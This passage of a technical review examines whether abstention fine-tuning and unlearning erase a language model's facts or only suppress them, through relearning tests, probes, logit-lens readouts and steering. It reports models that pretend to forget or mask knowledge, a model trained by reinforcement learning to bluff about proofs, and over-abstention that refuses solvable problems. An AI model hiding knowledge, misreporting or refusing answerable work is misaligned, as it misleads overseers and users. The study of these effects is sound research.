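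These methods try to remove facts from the model, whereas abstention fine-tuning only teaches it a different reply. If most facts survive the removal methods, they seem likely to survive abstention fine-tuning too, although no model in this experiment learned to abstain.

Retraining can bring answers back even without any related facts. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had seemingly lost its knowledge of a set of news articles. To restore its ability to answer questions, the researchers fine-tuned it on general instructions and replies, which were unlikely to contain the news. Its knowledge of the articles also returned.

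Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that a model trained to unlearn by answering "I don't know" refused many open questions about hazardous biology but still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions where it had to choose an option. They call this masked knowledge. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make the same argument about models that process images as well as text. If a model can still pick the right answers when it has to choose, retraining it on some of the questions should bring back many of the answers to questions left out of the retraining.

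### A collapse within 150 steps

The best-known relearning experiment used invented facts, so the model couldn't have learned them elsewhere. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, without training the model to abstain. They generated 200,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. One biography gave Curtis Chase Emley's birthday as May 28, 1952.

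The team next fine-tuned the model to answer questions about people it already knew. This taught it the question-and-answer format but no new facts. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, whose details it had to learn from the answers.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps. At 48 questions a step, the model had trained on about 7,200 questions by then, or 6 percent of the new set. It seems implausible that so little training could erase the details of tens of thousands of people.

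To test this, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy once on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100 percent right. A copy from the end of training, 62,500 steps in, still got 96 percent. Without the retraining, accuracy on the old questions never rose much above 20 percent after the collapse.

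Guessing can't explain those scores, because the model had to produce the whole answer exactly, and there were 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities and more than 67,000 birthdays. If the retraining questions gave a person's employer, the model could have inferred where that person worked, because each employer had a fixed location. But this would affect only one question in six, so the other answers must have come from the original training.

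The experiment is stronger evidence that the answers survived than that they return quickly. The old questions covered 50,000 people, so retraining on half of them meant about 150,000 questions, roughly 20 times as many as the model had seen when its accuracy collapsed. A much shorter retraining might have been enough, but this result doesn't show that.

Zheng and colleagues define spurious forgetting as a drop in performance that training on unrelated facts can reverse. They attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Their main evidence is the directions in which training changed the weights. The first 150 steps changed them in much the same directions as the earlier question-and-answer training had, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially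 in the layers nearest the input.

If those early layers control access to the facts, leaving them unchanged should protect the old answers. Freezing those layers and stopping training once the model had learned the new facts raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent. Mixing in 20 percent of the old questions raised it to 77 percent. Both figures are well below the 96 percent recovered in the relearning test, so freezing those layers doesn't prevent most of the loss of access.

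### How hundreds of facts can disappear together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, give a more detailed explanation, again for models learning new facts. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about 4,000 fictional people, in two groups of 2,000 that had no cities, employers or other details in common. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose details all came from those used in the second group.

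Accuracy on the first group fell to 12 percent, partly recovered while the model continued to train on the new people alone, then declined again, more slowly. That training contained none of the first group's facts, so the answers that returned must have been in the weights throughout.

Even at the lowest point, when the researchers ranked only the first group's answers, the correct one came first for 86 percent of the facts. The model could still tell these answers apart, but it was giving answers from the second group.

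A simplified model shows how this can happen. Each question about a fact has a key, a list of numbers that identifies it:

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

The part μ is common to all questions, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by its weights to get a hidden state h, from which it reads the answer. When it trains on new facts, the hidden state of an old fact changes at a rate of about

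−α × δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, their error signals point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the answers come from one part of it, the signals agree, and every old fact shifts in the same direction at once. The network then favours the new answers for old questions too.

The model makes this shared change much faster than it learns individual facts. The simulations used 128 new facts and an α of 0.5. Each new fact's own error entered its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the average error entered every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times as large.

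The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part that identifies each fact shrinks as the shared shift grows. This helps at first, because the network's predictions about the new facts are wrong. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift becomes a hindrance, so training reverses it and the old answers return.

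Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 422 ordinary facts. It got 87 percent right before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts about invented people or real products, and compared its weights with the originals at each stage. They removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, which should carry most of the shared shift. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table gives the percentage of the 422 facts the model got right.

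| New facts | Training step | After fine-tuning | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

The removed direction made up only about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical change, yet it accounted for most of the lost answers. Removing it partly restores the original weights, so this edit alone can't prove that the fine-tuned weights still held the answers. It does show that most of the damage came from one change common to many facts rather than from separate damage to each.

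Old answers returned by themselves only when the new facts were about invented people. When the new facts were about products, the shared shift kept helping the model with the new answers because a product's name often hints at its maker, so training never reversed the shift.

Abstention fine-tuning resembles an extreme version of the product case, because its refusals are far more alike than the new answers in these experiments. Even the 100 different refusals used in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) don't depend on the fact being asked about. A shared shift towards refusal could therefore satisfy all the training examples marked "I don't know", without the model having to learn individual facts, which might reverse the shift. If so, the theory predicts that known answers stay hidden but largely intact. The known questions in the training data, whose targets are answers, should counteract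 this shift. Palit and colleagues didn't test the prediction about hidden answers, because they didn't train any model to refuse.

The same mechanism explains why retraining on some facts can bring back others. In the simplified model, the researchers mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training data. Accuracy on the other old facts fell to a low of 50 percent, compared with 17 percent without the mixing, because the repeated facts counteracted a shift that affected all the old facts. Repeating a single fact had almost no effect, because the network soon learned that fact separately. A relearning test that uses only a few items could therefore fail to bring back the other answers even if most of them are still there.

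### When admitting ignorance is what disappears

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied the opposite problem to over-abstention. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model was much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions, such as those based on a false premise. They then trained it on examples of saying "I don't know", and much of its earlier honesty returned after about 60 updates.

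Shi and colleagues also trained a probe on the original model's activations to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The same probe still worked well on the fine-tuned model without adjustment. They conclude that fine-tuning had left the model's awareness of its limits intact and damaged only its ability to express that awareness.

The rapid recovery is weaker evidence for this than the probe, because models can learn to refuse very quickly. Che and colleagues' model almost stopped answering within ten steps. Shi and colleagues don't compare the 60 updates with the number that a model that had never learned to admit ignorance would need.

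Their results also suggest that some of the recovery was indiscriminate refusal. On the false-premise questions, training on "I don't know" examples raised the F1 score from 56.5 to 68.6. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 66.7. The gap between the trained model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions also shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points, so refusals must have increased more on the answerable questions.

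Shi and colleagues propose a more selective repair that resets some of the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. For each neuron, they measure how sensitive two tasks are to changes in its weights. One task is admitting ignorance and the other is answering HotpotQA questions. They rank neurons by

s_h × log(s_h / s_t)

where s_h is the sensitivity for admitting ignorance and s_t the sensitivity for HotpotQA. A high score means that a neuron matters for the first task and relatively little for the second. They select the top half of the neurons in the layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most. They then return the weights of the selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning and adjust them slightly to fit the rest of the network.

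The repair needs only 256 examples and changes 20 percent of the model's weights. The average gap in refusal rates across five sets of questions rose from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.7 to 30.3 percent. But the gap fell to 17.6 points on the false-premise questions alone.

The study supports the claim that a model's tendency to say "I don't know" can change a great deal while its internal signs of ignorance stay much the same. It doesn't show whether the model retains answers. Unanswerable questions have no correct answers to remember, so a model could pass these tests after forgetting every fact it had learned. The repair wouldn't work as a test for hidden answers either, because restoring old weights that contain a fact can bring it back even if fine-tuning had erased it.

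### A stored fact or a good starting point

A model that has forgotten facts might still relearn them quickly, because it may retain information about the names in the questions, the usual form of the answers and which answers are plausible. For this reason, Deeb and Roger object to using the speed of relearning to measure forgetting. If a model regains its accuracy in 50 steps, there is no obvious number of steps to compare that with.

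Testing the model on items left out of the retraining answers most of this objection. A good starting point helps a model learn the facts in its training data, but the retraining data in Zheng and colleagues' experiment contained nothing about the birthdays in the test. Real facts are harder to separate into retraining and test sets, because retraining on some of them can make the model better at guessing others. Several comparisons help to rule out improved guessing.

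| Comparison after the same retraining | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Never-known questions, also held out | How often the trained model guesses correctly once it starts answering |
| The starting model on the same questions | How many answers the retraining itself disrupts |
| A similar model that never learned the facts | How far general ability and leaks can raise the score |

With the first two comparisons, the correction for lucky guesses used in forced-answer tests also gives the share of withheld answers that the retraining recovers. The only change is that P₀ replaces 1:

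recovered share = (P − g) / (P₀ − g)

Here P is the trained model's accuracy on held-out known questions that it used to refuse, and g is its accuracy on never-known questions. P₀ is the starting model's accuracy on the same questions as P. All three are measured after the same retraining. If P is 70 percent, g is 6 percent and P₀ is 90 percent, the recovered share is 64/84, or about 76 percent. If P is 8 percent instead, the share is about 2 percent, however quickly the model learned the retraining items.

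Questions whose answers the model never knew are an imperfect control, because those answers tend to be more obscure. A model that guesses "the United States" will be right more often on questions it could once answer than on ones it never could. Comparing it with a model that never learned the facts avoids this problem, since both models get the same questions. But researchers can rarely obtain such a model for ordinary knowledge, because they would have to train it from scratch on text without those facts.

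Invented facts make this control practical. Researchers could teach one model about a group of fictional people, leave those people out of a second model's training, and then teach both to refuse questions about them. They would next retrain both models to answer questions about other people. If the first model then did better on questions about the fictional people, its advantage would have to come from facts that survived the refusal training. However, Deeb and Roger found signs that facts added in a short fine-tuning phase are easier to remove than those from the original training, so a test on recently taught facts could make refusal training look more destructive than it is.

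## Internal evidence: probes, layer readouts and steering

Forced-answer and relearning tests both depend on the model eventually producing an answer. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations, where it may be present even when the reply is "I don't know". They can read the activations with probes and the logit lens. They can also use steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and observing how the reply changes.

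### Three signals that are easy to confuse

A model's activations can contain at least three signals that affect whether it answers a question, and any one of them can remain without the others.

| Signal | In the example of Australia's capital | What it shows if it survives abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | The question has an answer, and Australia is a familiar name | The model still recognises what the question is about |
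| Reliability | The model's answer would probably be right | The model can still estimate its own accuracy |
| The answer itself | Canberra fits better than Sydney | The model still links Australia to Canberra |

Suppose training has destroyed the link between Australia and Canberra. The model will still recognise Australia as a real country with a capital, so a probe for answerability will work as well as before. A probe for reliability may work too, because a model can estimate its accuracy from the topic, as some models in Yax and colleagues' experiments did. A probe gives direct evidence that the answer survives only if it scores Canberra above Sydney without having learned that fact from its own training examples.

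Shi and colleagues' probe measured answerability, and Zhang and colleagues' probe, used with TruthRL, measured reliability. Both help explain why a model refuses, but neither can show that the model still has the answer.

Most of these probes are linear. They compute a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. The probe predicts "correct" if s is above zero. The list w defines a direction in the activations, and b sets the cut-off. A probe can rank examples well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place, so researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one, wherever the cut-off lies.

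### An answer hidden by a threshold

A model can compute the right answer internally and still give the wrong one because its internal cut-off between answers is misplaced. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a clear case, although it tested verification, not abstention. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, was given some premises and a possible conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. It followed in half of the 1,200 cases, and in the other half a single edit, such as a swapped name, had made it invalid. The model answered yes every time, so it scored 50 percent.

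Its choice depended on the margin between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into word probabilities:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model says yes if the margin, m, is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2, the model says yes to both, but a threshold of 3 would separate them.

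Villuri and colleagues therefore replaced zero with a fitted threshold. They fitted it on 29 of the 30 proof structures in the data, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every structure. With a threshold of about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples centred the margins on zero, mostly kept their order, and raised accuracy to 81.4 percent.

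In Che and colleagues' collapsed model, the median probability of answering an easy question had fallen to about 0.00002, a log-odds of about −10.8. Adding 11 to the log-odds would have made the model answer slightly more often than not. But the comparison with the verification test covers only the decision to answer, because that test's prompt already contained the conclusion and the model never had to recall anything.

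A probe on the model's eighteenth layer reached an AUC of 0.964, somewhat better than the margin's 0.887. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three reasons for an uninformative reply. If both the probe and the margin rank the cases well, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe does, the information is in the activations but the output doesn't reflect it. If neither does, there may be no information to recover.

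They found something close to the last case when they asked the same model to follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid and check its final position. The model again always said yes, but the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The probe detected a hidden judgment in the earlier task and did not falsely detect one in this task.

Other faults can look similar from the outside. When the team asked a larger model to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", one version of the prompt produced an AUC of 0.03. The model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and changing the threshold could not fix that. Similarly, making an abstaining model more willing to answer may not solve its problem.

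### Choosing "forgot" in the final layer

The logit lens can show at which layer a refusal becomes the most probable reply. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, used it on Llama 2 and Mistral models they had trained to claim, on request, to have forgotten something. Their method was a form of unlearning in which the prompt names what to forget, rather than abstention fine-tuning.

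The model was trained to answer "forgot" if the prompt marked "Paris" as something to forget and then asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but to answer normally if the prompt marked "Japan" instead. On a small test set, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "forgot" to every question where it was supposed to and answered 80 percent of the others correctly.

The logit lens showed "Paris" as a likely next word at a position shortly before the end of the prompt, whichever word the prompt marked. At the last position, "forgot" became the most probable word only in the final layer. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that the models were pretending to forget.

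The model is probably withholding answers rather than forgetting them, but the layer readings are weaker evidence of this than they seem. The prompt that tells the model to forget "Paris" contains that word, so the model could have copied it instead of recalling it. The prompt that tells it to forget "Japan" avoids this problem, but the model isn't withholding anything in that case. The best evidence is that the same weights can answer a question when the prompt tells the model to forget an unrelated word.

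The team also scored how consistently the right answer was the most probable word across the layers. They define the score as a count of layers, but the published values run from 0 to 0.42, so the values must be shares or averages. Either way, in most layers the right answer was not the most probable word.

These scores also show how the logit lens can miss a stored fact. When the team trained only the last layer, seven of the eight scores were 0.00. The earlier layers kept their original weights, so the training could not have erased the facts stored there, which were in a form the logit lens could not detect. The team instead interpreted the zeros as more aggressive forgetting.

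Ling and colleagues followed only the word for refusing. A better test for abstention training would also follow the first word of the right answer through the layers of both the starting model and the trained model. It would compare that word with plausible wrong answers, because "Canberra" might rank high merely because it is an Australian city.

### How an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal

A refusal can also begin much earlier than the final layer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models, which they did not fine-tune to abstain. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the model read a name it knew facts about, such as that of a famous athlete or film, and others when it read a name it didn't recognise.

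Steering these features changed the model's replies. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse questions about people and things it knew, and it invented facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss when a known-name feature was strengthened. The researchers had found the features using the base model, before chat training, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse based on a recognition signal it already had.

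The unknown-name features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. If abstention training strengthens such features, a fact could remain in the weights but never reach that position. A logit lens applied there would show no trace of the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten it.

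Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related circuit in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that features for "can't answer" are active by default and that a familiar name suppresses them. Michael Jordan's name is familiar, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport he plays. It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

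The circuit also fails in the opposite way. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model didn't have a correct answer ready. Familiarity is therefore evidence about whether the model can answer a question, but not about what the answer is.

Abstention training could act on this circuit to make a model say "I don't know" too often without damaging the facts it has stored. The training might strengthen the default "can't answer" features, or weaken the link that lets a familiar name suppress them. This is a hypothesis, since neither study trained a model to abstain.

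### A shared direction for refusals

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models after abstention fine-tuning. They trained the models with CRaFT, the method from Zhu and colleagues, and then with FalseReject, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones that resemble them.

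The team then built 213 sets of four similar questions. In a typical set, one question asks for something about an invented or unverifiable target, which the model can't know. Another asks about a real but sensitive target, which the model shouldn't reveal. The remaining two are matched controls that the model will answer. For each kind of refusal, the team computed a direction:

d = average of (activations on the refused question − activations on its control)

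Subtracting the control removes much of what the two questions share, such as topic and wording. The directions for lack of knowledge and for safety were similar. At the layer where they were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three trained models. It was already between 0.71 and 0.79 in the same models before this training, so the training seems to have used an existing refusal mechanism.

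In a logit-lens readout, the part common to both directions made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more probable and words such as "yes" and "sure" less probable. The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers, where safety refusals favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

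In a steering test, adding either direction to the activations while the models processed control questions generally increased refusals, most in Llama and least in Gemma. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a model can refuse in this way without losing any stored knowledge.

However, the knowledge questions in this dataset are about things that don't exist or that nobody can verify, so the model has no answers to retain. The steering test also added the refusal direction. Testing for suppressed answers would require subtracting it while the model processes questions that have real answers but that it refuses to answer.

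The team also checked the training itself by testing each model on TriviaQA before training, after CRaFT, and after the safety training that followed. The results give more evidence about retained facts. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused.

| Model | Starting model | After CRaFT | After CRaFT, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
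| Llama-3-8B | 63.1 / 19.8 / 17.2 | 51.6 / 8.7 / 39.7 | 57.5 / 12.0 / 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 / 30.3 / 24.5 | 43.8 / 11.0 / 45.2 | 44.8 / 11.6 / 43.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2 / 19.6 / 12.2 | 53.3 / 9.2 / 37.5 | 67.5 / 8.8 / 23.7 |

CRaFT lowered Gemma's correct answers by 15 points, and the safety training restored 14 of them. Examples about harmful requests are unlikely to contain the answers to trivia questions, so the safety training serves as an accidental relearning test. Gemma's wrong answers didn't increase, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. Llama regained about half of its loss, but it also gave more than one new wrong answer for every two correct answers it regained. Qwen had lost too little for its recovery to be strong evidence.

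These are only totals, and the comparison includes no questions whose answers the model never knew. But it comes from real abstention fine-tuning, and the simplest explanation for Gemma's result is that most of the missing answers were suppressed.

### What general post-training leaves in place

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares Llama and Mistral base models with versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training is much broader than abstention fine-tuning, and the study examines refusals of harmful requests rather than admissions of ignorance. The comparison still shows which parts of a model tend to change when developers train it to behave differently.

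The team used causal tracing to locate facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then ran it on a false statement about Seattle, replaced one set of activations at a time with the saved version, and measured how far the model's answer moved from false to true. Large shifts show where the model uses the fact.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the team had first set the lower half of the scale to zero, so the maps would not show changes in places with weaker influence. Activations from the base model usually worked when the team inserted them into the post-trained model, but inserting the post-trained model's activations into the base model often failed. This suggests that post-training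 kept the old ways of representing facts and added new ones.

The direction that separated true from false statements in the base model also separated them after instruction training. On six sets of statements, a probe fitted to the base model classified the instruction-trained model's activations with an accuracy less than 4 points from that of a probe fitted to the instruction-trained model itself.

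Refusal changed much more. When Du and colleagues added the instruction-trained model's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused 100 percent of harmless requests. When they added the base model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8 percent. Together with the work on known-entity features, this suggests that training can leave facts and recognition signals largely intact while creating a new mechanism for declining to answer. Abstention fine-tuning may do the same, but it trains the model directly against giving factual answers, so it has more opportunity to damage them.

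### Answers a model ranks correctly but rarely gives

The clearest evidence about the answer itself comes from the probe in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues ranked the same candidate answers in two ways, by the probe and by the probabilities the models gave them. On average, the probe scored about 40 percent higher in relative terms, which would be the gap between scores of 0.70 and 0.50.

These models had the gap without abstention training, so someone who probed only a trained model could wrongly attribute the gap to the training. The right comparison is between the model before and after training, using the same questions and candidate answers.

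The result also complicates the use of never-known questions as a control. They work well in tests where the model has to answer, but a probe may still identify some answers the model never produced.

Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller gap in their verification test. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the 0.6B model and by only 0.008 for an 8B model from the same family. They argue that much of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities but is obscured by a badly placed threshold. This may be less true of factual recall, where an answer competes with every other possible string of words rather than one alternative. But anyone claiming that a probe has found a hidden answer should first check whether the model's own probabilities rank it just as well.

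### Whether the probe has learned the answer itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. If its training examples include "Canberra" as the correct capital of Australia, it can mark that answer as correct for any model that represents the words distinctly. Researchers therefore have to test it on facts absent from its training, not just on reworded questions about the same facts.

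Even on new facts, a probe can succeed by recognising plausible answers. A precise date may look more trustworthy than a vague one, and "Canberra" is a more likely capital than "Bondi Beach" whichever country the question names. Villuri and colleagues measured this effect by giving the model only the conclusion, without the premises. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success didn't require reasoning from the premises.

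The AUC dropped much more, from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them, when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles exchanged. For factual questions, the equivalent controls are to show the candidate answer alone or after a different question, and to use wrong answers of the same type, such as other capitals.

The visible text of an answer can also reveal whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, a simple classifier using ten surface features, including length and format, beat the probe on a 4B model, with an AUC of 0.947 compared with 0.818 under the same strict grading. The models often failed by writing fragments, which the classifier could detect without assessing logical validity. Studies that probe answers for hidden knowledge need a similar baseline.

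The strongest control, as in a relearning test, is a similar model that never learned the facts. If researchers fit the same kind of probe to both models, any success on the control model would come from how plausible the answers are or from the probe's own training.

### Whether the model can use what the probe finds

A model's activations may contain information that doesn't affect its reply. A probe might find "Canberra" in one layer even though later layers no longer use it. In that case, the model couldn't output the word no matter how insistently a user asked.

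To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Du and colleagues added the direction that separates true from false statements while a model judged false statements, and subtracted it while the model judged true ones. In the Llama family, this shifted the verdicts by 61 to 92 percent of the largest possible amount, depending on the model and the statements. The models were therefore using something closely connected to what the probe had found. Researchers can also add a random direction of the same size, as Son and colleagues did in their steering test, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

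For abstention, the most useful intervention would be to subtract a refusal direction from the model's activations while it processes questions it used to answer. The researcher would compute the direction from other questions and apply the same one to every test question. A single direction can't contain hundreds of different answers, so if the model then answered these questions correctly more often than questions it could never answer, the extra correct answers would have come from the model.

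Replacing the trained model's activations with the starting model's activations for the same question would not fairly test whether the trained model still has the answer. The starting model's activations may already contain "Canberra", so the replacement could supply the answer. Retraining a model on the answers it is supposed to recover has the same flaw.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can examine a retrained model with a new probe or with one fitted before the retraining. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fitted new probes in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, which studied skills rather than facts or abstention. Using 21 tasks with two possible answers, they trained Llama 2 7B to choose correctly, then trained it on randomly chosen answers. On some tasks, this brought its accuracy on new questions close to chance. A new probe could still separate correct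 answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

The experiment shows that useful information remained in the activations. It doesn't show that the information kept its original form, because a new probe adapts to whatever changes the training made. Later layers that relied on the old form may not have adapted in the same way, so they may no longer be able to use the information if it is now encoded differently.

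A frozen probe, which keeps its weights and cut-off from before the training, can reveal such a change. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) fitted one to a 3B Qwen model before reinforcement learning taught the model to bluff. The model received facts and rules and had to decide whether they implied a particular goal. Training rewarded it for claiming that the goal followed, even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model ended up claiming this about nearly every problem.

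In all ten models, the frozen probe still separated goals that followed from goals that didn't, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cut-off, it misclassified between 55 and 98 percent of the problems in which the goal did not follow, because their scores had moved past the cut-off in the same direction as the model's replies. In runs that ended honestly, including some that had collapsed and recovered, the probe still classified between 91 and 99.6 percent of problems correctly at the original cut-off.

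The frozen probe's accuracy alone would have suggested that the bluffing models had lost the distinction between the two kinds of problem. Refitting the probe could have hidden the shift by setting a new cut-off. Using both kinds of probe, and reporting the frozen probe's ranking separately from its accuracy, helps to tell a lost distinction from a shifted one.

| Frozen probe, old cut-off | Frozen probe, ranking | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
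|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The information is largely where it was |
| Fails | Works | Works | The scores have shifted, but the distinction remains |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The information has changed form, or the new probe has learned the task itself |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information may be gone, or a linear probe can't read it |

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a 1.5B Qwen model to answer school mathematics problems or abstain. In both runs with a penalty of about 9.4 points for a wrong answer, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99 percent of new problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90 percent, and the starting model probably exceeded that on many of those problems. The probe results come from the logic problems, so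 they don't show whether the mathematics model still represented the solutions it had stopped giving.

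## When withheld knowledge is eventually erased

A model can withhold an answer early in fine-tuning and lose it later. Che and colleagues' 1.5B models still had most of their answers after thousands of steps of near-total refusal, but their accuracy when forced to answer fell by about 3 points near the end, which could be the start of forgetting. The most detailed study of how suppression turns into erasure uses an artificial language instead of facts.

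### A grammar with deleted rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. None of the models learned to say "I don't know".

In a tiny version of such a grammar, a hidden symbol A can appear in the text as "p q" or "r p", and a hidden symbol B as "q q" or "s r". If B always follows A, the grammar allows four sequences, such as "p q s r". A model that reads "r p" can predict what follows only if it has learned that "r p" is a way of writing A. Deleting the rule for "r p" means fine-tuning the model on data in which A always appears as "p q". The model should then stop writing "r p", but it may still recognize it as A.

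The real grammar had 24 symbols and four levels of rules, and its sequences were 16 tokens long. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions, and the team deleted three of them. They trained the model for a million steps on the full grammar and then for up to ten million on the reduced one.

To measure the output, they let the model write freely and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate fell from about one half to nearly zero and stayed low.

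To measure the representations, they replaced one permitted expansion in a sequence with a deleted one that meant the same thing, then compared the model's activations for the two versions. The activations remained almost identical long after the deleted rules had disappeared from the output, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more steps. A probe for the hidden symbol gave the same result. It was trained only on permitted expansions, so it couldn't have learned the deleted rules itself.

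The model could also interpret deleted rules that it no longer wrote. When the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model usually used permitted rules to write a second half that fitted. In the tiny example, it would read "r p" as A and write B. Much later in training, its continuations stopped fitting first halves that contained deleted rules, but still fitted the others.

Luo and colleagues also retrained copies of one model on the full grammar. Copies retrained before the representations decayed relearned the rules at the top three levels much faster than a new network learned them, while those retrained after the decay kept this advantage only at the top level. But relearning had already begun to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore result from deep suppression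 as well as from erasure.

### Why a lower learning rate delays erasure more than suppression

The gap between the two changes comes from how the weights move. The team used Adam, a common training method that rescales each update so that its size is roughly the learning rate, η, however strong the training signal is. If the signal keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. Random pushes mostly cancel, so they move it only about η × √t. The number of steps it takes to move a distance d is therefore about

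d/η for a steady push, and (d/η)² for random pushes

Suppression results from a steady push against the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues attribute erasure to random differences between training batches, which gradually move the weights that hold the representations. As an invented example, suppose that at some learning rate suppression takes 1,000 steps and erasure takes a million. The table shows how these numbers would change.

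| Learning rate | Steps to suppression | Steps to erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 100 | 10,000 |
| Original | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Ten times lower | 10,000 | 100 million |

The experiments covered learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003. Suppression takes ten times as long at the lowest rate as at the highest, and erasure takes a hundred times as long. The output curves lined up when the team multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, and the representation curves lined up when they multiplied it by the square of the rate.

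A lower learning rate should therefore protect hidden knowledge, even if the developer trains for longer to reach the same level of suppression. In the example, taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate produces the same steady movement but divides the random movement by √10, or about 3.2.

Another experiment separated the two causes by changing the training loss to ignore any token that was already very improbable. This removed the pressure against deleted rules once the model had nearly stopped using them. The output stopped changing, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure to suppress the rules therefore wasn't what erased them.

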